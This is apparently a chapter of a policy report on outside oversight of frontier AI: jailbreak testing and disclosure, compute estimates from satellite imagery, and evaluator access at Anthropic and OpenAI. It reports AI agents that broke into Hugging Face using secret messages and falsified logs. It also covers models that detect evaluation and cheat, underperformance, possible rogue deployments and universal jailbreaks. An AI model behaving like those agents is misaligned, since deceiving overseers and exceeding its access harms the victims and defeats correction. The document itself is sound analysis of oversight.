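State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposes that the law cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would also require developers to monitor their models for potential serious incidents.

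The proposal would be a considerable improvement. It would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring anyone to be hurt, and the word "could" might extend it to some near misses. The duty to monitor would also make it harder for a company to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. However, the proposal appears to require both a security bypass and a threat to someone else's confidential information. OpenAI's GitHub incident would probably not qualify, because the results the model published belonged to OpenAI. An agent that took over a website without exposing private data might not qualify either, even though its developer had lost control of it in much the same way.

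## What outsiders learn by testing released models and tracking data centres

Anyone who buys access to a released model can test it without waiting for the developer to report a problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because the results are evidence about the actual system and reflect how it would behave in practice. The method also works whatever a model's internal design, so testers can run the same tests on models from several companies.

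### What tests of released models can find

The simplest tests measure capability by giving a model problems with known answers and counting how many it solves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many such tests into an index. According to its *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Outsiders can use a common index to find weaknesses like this, which companies have little reason to advertise.

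Testers can also check a system card's claims about safeguards by trying to get prohibited help from the model. They often use a jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research in which one of them tried combinations of simple, publicly available techniques on four frontier models. Two of the models had tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

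In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS emailed xAI about another universal jailbreak. His screenshots of the model's answers included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the flaw anyway, but he could find out only by trying the jailbreak again. Adam Gleave has personal contacts at several developers because the nonprofit he runs, FAR.AI, tests models for them before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

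These results show that safeguards failed, but not whether the instructions would have produced a working weapon. Few independent testers have the expertise to determine that safely.

Tests can also give clues about a model's design, which developers rarely disclose. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a September 2026 experiment that timed how long four models took to start answering as prompts grew longer. Doubling a long prompt would roughly quadruple the delay for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, where it grew with the square of the prompt's length, but only roughly double it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to process long inputs differently, but timing alone cannot separate the effect of a model's design from that of the software and hardware running it.

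Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but the model may also have picked up the name from AI-written text on the web. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore give the finding little weight as evidence about GLM-5's training data.

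### What the tests cannot reach

One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but failing to find one proves much less, because nobody can try every possible input. This point is central to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). If a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a product that received a billion requests a day would give about a million harmful answers a day. This upper limit holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and attackers' requests differ from random ones because attackers deliberately search for the rare wording that works.

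Casper and colleagues also point out that outsiders cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a request fails, the cause could be a filter, the model's own refusal or the user interface cutting the answer short. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common difficulty for researchers. The cause matters because a model that depends on a filter becomes dangerous once someone gets around the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answer provides limited help because the explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

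The raw chain of thought is better evidence, but developers usually hide it from customers. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the chain of thought can help evaluators tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing or underperforming. Usage limits can also stop testers of the public version from running enough trials for a reliable result. Someone who stole the model's weights could remove its safeguards, so tests of the public version may understate what a thief would gain.

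Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous research often needs continued access to a fixed version, and Charnock and colleagues consider such access important for replication. If a second team cannot reproduce a jailbreak, outsiders often cannot tell whether the company quietly fixed the flaw or the first team made a mistake.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that models are cheating more and learning to tell when someone is evaluating them. A tester who sees good behaviour then has to work out whether the model would behave the same way with an ordinary user. More tests of the same kind would not settle this, because the model could recognise those too.

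Outsiders also cannot use any of these methods on a model that the developer has not released. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal evaluations, so release is no longer the important barrier. If he is right, even well-designed tests of released models start too late to catch some of the most serious failures.

### Obstacles for independent testers

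Companies also restrict research on the models they sell. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work that uncovers flaws, including jailbreaking. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but can also use them to close a researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had tested its image generator and found a "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

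American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who exceed their authorised access to a computer, and copyright law restricts getting around technical protections. It is unclear how these laws apply to jailbreaking, and that uncertainty alone can affect what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who may choose milder attacks to avoid trouble or share sensitive findings with only a few close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people already doing this work, so it cannot show how many others the rules deterred.

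Axios reports that tests of models' hacking skills are also becoming prohibitively expensive because bigger tests use ever more computing power. Older tests are cheaper, but many frontier models now score so highly on them that the results barely distinguish one model from another. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that to build a harder hacking test responsibly, his team would need to buy information about unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 of them for a test could cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

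### Safe harbour and the disclosure of flaws

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments, called safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It also treats their testing as authorised and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts it wrongly suspended. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

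In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw protection from a critic. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that will not share control could at least publish its criteria and its decisions on appeals. Neither safe harbour would protect researchers from criminal prosecution; governments would have to provide that protection.

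OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run programmes that reward people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing flaws without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

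Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback forms inside its products, which provide no way to describe how a jailbreak works. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may be true of some fixes, but a company still benefits from knowing which attacks work.

Companies can reasonably keep a jailbreak secret until they fix it, since criminals could use it in the meantime. Indefinite secrecy is harder to defend because it prevents regulators and the public from learning how common these flaws are and how quickly companies fix them. It may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

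Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is much more open. The company set it up after the American government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme does not pay for findings and covers only jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this programme is more open than the one for weapons. Another reason could be that software companies can patch flaws that hackers exploit, while nobody can recall published instructions for a weapon.

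Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports by a common standard, alert all affected companies at once and let researchers publish after a limited delay. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool's success depends on developers choosing to engage, and they have some reason not to, since an acknowledged report, like a worrying test result, could help someone sue them.

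### How Epoch AI estimates a data centre's computing power

Outsiders can also study the buildings where companies train and run their models. A large data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses these images:

1. **Find the site.** Researchers follow news reports, company announcements and permits. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.
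2. **Count the cooling units.** High-resolution images show the type of unit and the number and size of its fans.
3. **Estimate the cooling capacity.** A statistical model, based on specifications for hundreds of products, converts these features into the amount of heat each unit can remove.
4. **Estimate the IT power**, which is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. This equals the capacity per cooling unit, multiplied by the number of units and divided by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting.
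5. **Estimate the number of chips.** Epoch AI infers which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. It then divides the IT power by the power needed per chip, including the rest of the server and the network.
6. **Convert to a common unit.** The result is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

Where possible, the researchers compare their results with other evidence. Air-quality permits, for example, often list the number and capacity of backup generators.

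One of the buildings at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The capacity listed on a permit is 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 211.7 megawatts by standard conversions, which is less than 1% higher. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the whole data centre's IT power at 237 megawatts in September 2026 and its computing power at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

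Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that gives a range of roughly 170 to 330 megawatts. The error could be larger for unfamiliar sites, because the institute tuned its cooling model on some of the same reference figures it uses to measure accuracy. Researchers can also misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

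Estimating computing capacity from power adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI expects that by the third quarter of 2028, Omaha's IT power will rise by two-thirds while its computing capacity will grow about four and a half-fold. That implies nearly three times as much computing capacity per watt, so a wrong guess about which chips are used could matter more than miscounting the fans.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Some data centres, including those built to Amazon's standard design, have no obvious external cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to replicate.

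### From data centres to companies and models

Commercial records can show what satellite images miss. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI also compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale chip smuggling but does not prove it, since customs records can disagree for other reasons.

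Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in H100 equivalents, how much computing capacity five developers were using in December 2025. It combines data centre research with financial filings, analysts' estimates and company disclosures.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
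| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide computing between AI research and other work. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, often under contracts that keep secret which buildings they use. The figures also draw on OpenAI's own disclosures of its electrical capacity, such as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so they are not wholly independent of the developers.

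These totals have not yielded estimates of the computing used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. To estimate a single model's share of a company's total, outsiders would need to know how the company divided its computing. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 capacity to serve customers. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, generating synthetic data and training models it never released.

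Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 12% of those costs at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. They also assume that the main part of a training run typically achieves between 15% and 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. Applied to a frontier developer, these two ranges alone would make an estimate uncertain by a factor of more than four. An outsider would still have to divide the result among the company's models.

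A bigger research computing budget does not necessarily mean a bigger final training run. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though the company's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Researchers have also estimated training compute from a model's size and the quantity of its training data, but frontier developers now usually keep both secret. Another method infers training compute from benchmark scores, on the assumption that higher scores reflect more compute. Epoch AI used it to estimate that training Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and labelled the result low-precision. The method has become less reliable as developers have found other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

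Data centre estimates can still show what a company could train. If Google used all the estimated capacity of its Omaha data centre for one training run, at 30% of the chips' theoretical top speed, the run would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about ten days. Satellite images cannot show whether a company is using its chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

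## Outside assessors given access to internal models and records

A developer's own records can settle questions that satellite images leave open. In 2026 a few outside assessors began to get access to such records, unreleased models and the staff who build them. They get this access by agreement with the developer, so the developer has a say in what they examine and publish.

### Model access, information and time

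In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Outside assessors can have three levels of access to a model. The most limited is black-box access, which the developer can make more revealing by showing evaluators the raw chain of thought, switching off filters, or supplying a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access also shows evaluators some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators see and alter all the model's internal calculations.

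Grey-box access helps testers detect rare failures that black-box testing tends to miss. A tester who can read the model's output probabilities can estimate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if the model never gives it during testing. Further training can bring out abilities that a model's refusals hide. Deeper access is riskier for the developer, because evaluators could work out details of the model's design or leak a way past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with precautions used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file.

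Developers can give outside assessors information about a model's training data, the tools and settings it runs with, its safeguards, and the developer's own tests. What they share about those tests can range from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance gives an evaluator some context but doesn't show whether the internal tests were good.

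The European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mostly find obvious problems. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, leaving evaluators with results for a version it never releases.

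Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

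The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term, but it mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a company can comply with the Code while showing evaluators little more than a customer sees.

### What an auditor's conclusion rests on

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing whole companies, because even full access to a model would not show how the company uses and oversees it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

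*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how far auditors have to take the company's word:

- **AAL-1** was the peak of actual practice in January 2026. A conclusion rests heavily on information the company supplies and mostly concerns one system.
- **AAL-2** rests on more non-public information and less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
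- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any material deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

An AAL-1 conclusion about a system therefore depends on the company's information being accurate and complete. If AAL-4 cannot yet be achieved, no assessor can rule out that a developer has hidden something important. The paper also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and recommends that each finding lapse once its stated assumptions no longer hold.

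### What government institutes see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. CAISI studied how the system was built and later found two new security flaws in it.

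The British institute, AISI, saw more. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* lists prototypes, internal policy material, versions of models with some protections removed, and the chain of thought in monitoring models. AISI and OpenAI staff met weekly, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. But government evaluators do not always get generous terms, and AISI was among the evaluators that had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

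The public knows these details because OpenAI chose to publish them. AISI also publishes its own research. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which summarises two years of tests. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and it attributed the wide differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies had made. A summary of trends is useful to researchers, but a customer or legislator judging one company needs that company's results, which neither the report nor the confidential American pre-release reviews provide.

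### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR tested individual models for several years, often in partnership with their developers. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, was closer to an audit because it assessed how companies used AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

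According to METR, the exercise went as follows:

1. During a window from 16 February to 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
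4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

The report examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means (what harmful things agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

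METR qualified its finding with "plausibly", and the finding does not mean that a rogue deployment had happened. It was also about two months old when METR published it, and the companies may have had stronger models by then.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the process. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. There is no evidence that a fifth company joined and left, but outsiders would not know if one had. Companies could also redact or anonymise information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

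METR also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its findings are therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them, and would be little help to a regulator trying to identify which company most needed attention.

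METR depends on developers for access but has still disagreed with one in public. Earlier that month, it published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR, which had read additional non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

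METR's second exercise ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

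METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

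The estimate is rough, but outsiders without access could not have made it because it depends on models that Anthropic had not released, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. The access also seems to have changed the assessors' minds. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

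METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which allowed a rare comparison between a developer's public and internal accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

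The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

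### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives its main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. An opening notice explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the first exercise, METR reported no important redactions beyond any it had noted in the text. The second assessment therefore withheld far more from the public, although it gave clearer notice of what was missing.

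Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned in September against relying on evaluators' private judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of how humans could lose control of AI is too young for conventional auditing. Companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger.

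METR's own caveat supports her. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether another expert would have reached it. But McCandlish's concern about helping rivals go faster is also serious. Giving a second, independent assessor the same access would be one way to check METR's reading without publishing the evidence.

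Stronger publication rights do not guarantee that more evidence is published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, but Anthropic did neither. Their review relied only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the 11-week assessment drew on much more data that a competitor would want.

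### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Reuters reports that the researchers had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have based their conclusions on an incomplete record, and readers might not have known.

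OpenAI had described agents cooperating through message boards. The investigators also found secret messages and falsified logs, which bear on California's deception clause. OpenAI's technical report remained the main source on how the company had responded.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that their choices about what to write and redact were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Any investigator who needs an invitation has the same worry, and a legal right of entry would give them less reason to worry.

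### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside frontier companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Anthropic then named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first choice under the pledge, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or publish.

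In private negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised publicly. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

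Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. Evaluators had meanwhile published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that set out their minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

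On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

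Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- The third adds employee-like access. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Faculty, Anthropic's first choice, also has more limited access and publication rights than METR.

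A trial period for new evaluators is reasonable, since they could misread unfamiliar data or mishandle secrets, but it also gives them a reason to please the company, which decides who advances beyond it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and is a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic's criteria for choosing evaluators include independence, which rules out owning shares in the company, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them.

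### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the task, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), and discussions with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which set out each assessor's task.

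| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring still depends on agreeing its scope |
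| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

These agreements go well beyond the outside testing OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims. Apollo will still assess a fixed set of claims, such as that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use, but it will have training records and intermediate models to test them against.

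Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

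Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He welcomes the work and the choice of assessors, but thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI, which suggests some independence.

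Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. He may resent his dismissal, but the published terms support his main point. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for judging OpenAI's safety claims. The company also linked the agreements to the White House accord, and they may well satisfy it. But they fall short of employee-like access, since an ordinary employee can read colleagues' messages and talk to them without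 permission, and METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to that.

The rules on conversations could matter more than the missing Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not authorised approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive discussion. Such an employee could not discuss a problem with Apollo without managers knowing about the conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

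## Employees who report concerns

OpenAI employees who lack permission to talk to an outside assessor can still take a concern to a government agency. But the law may not protect them from retaliation, because whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

### When the danger is legal

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but protects only government employees. Laws for private companies usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as defrauding investors, and most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. According to the paper, it is unclear whether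 an OpenAI employee would have had any protection if they had foreseen that the company's hacking test could end in an attack on Hugging Face and had warned a government body.

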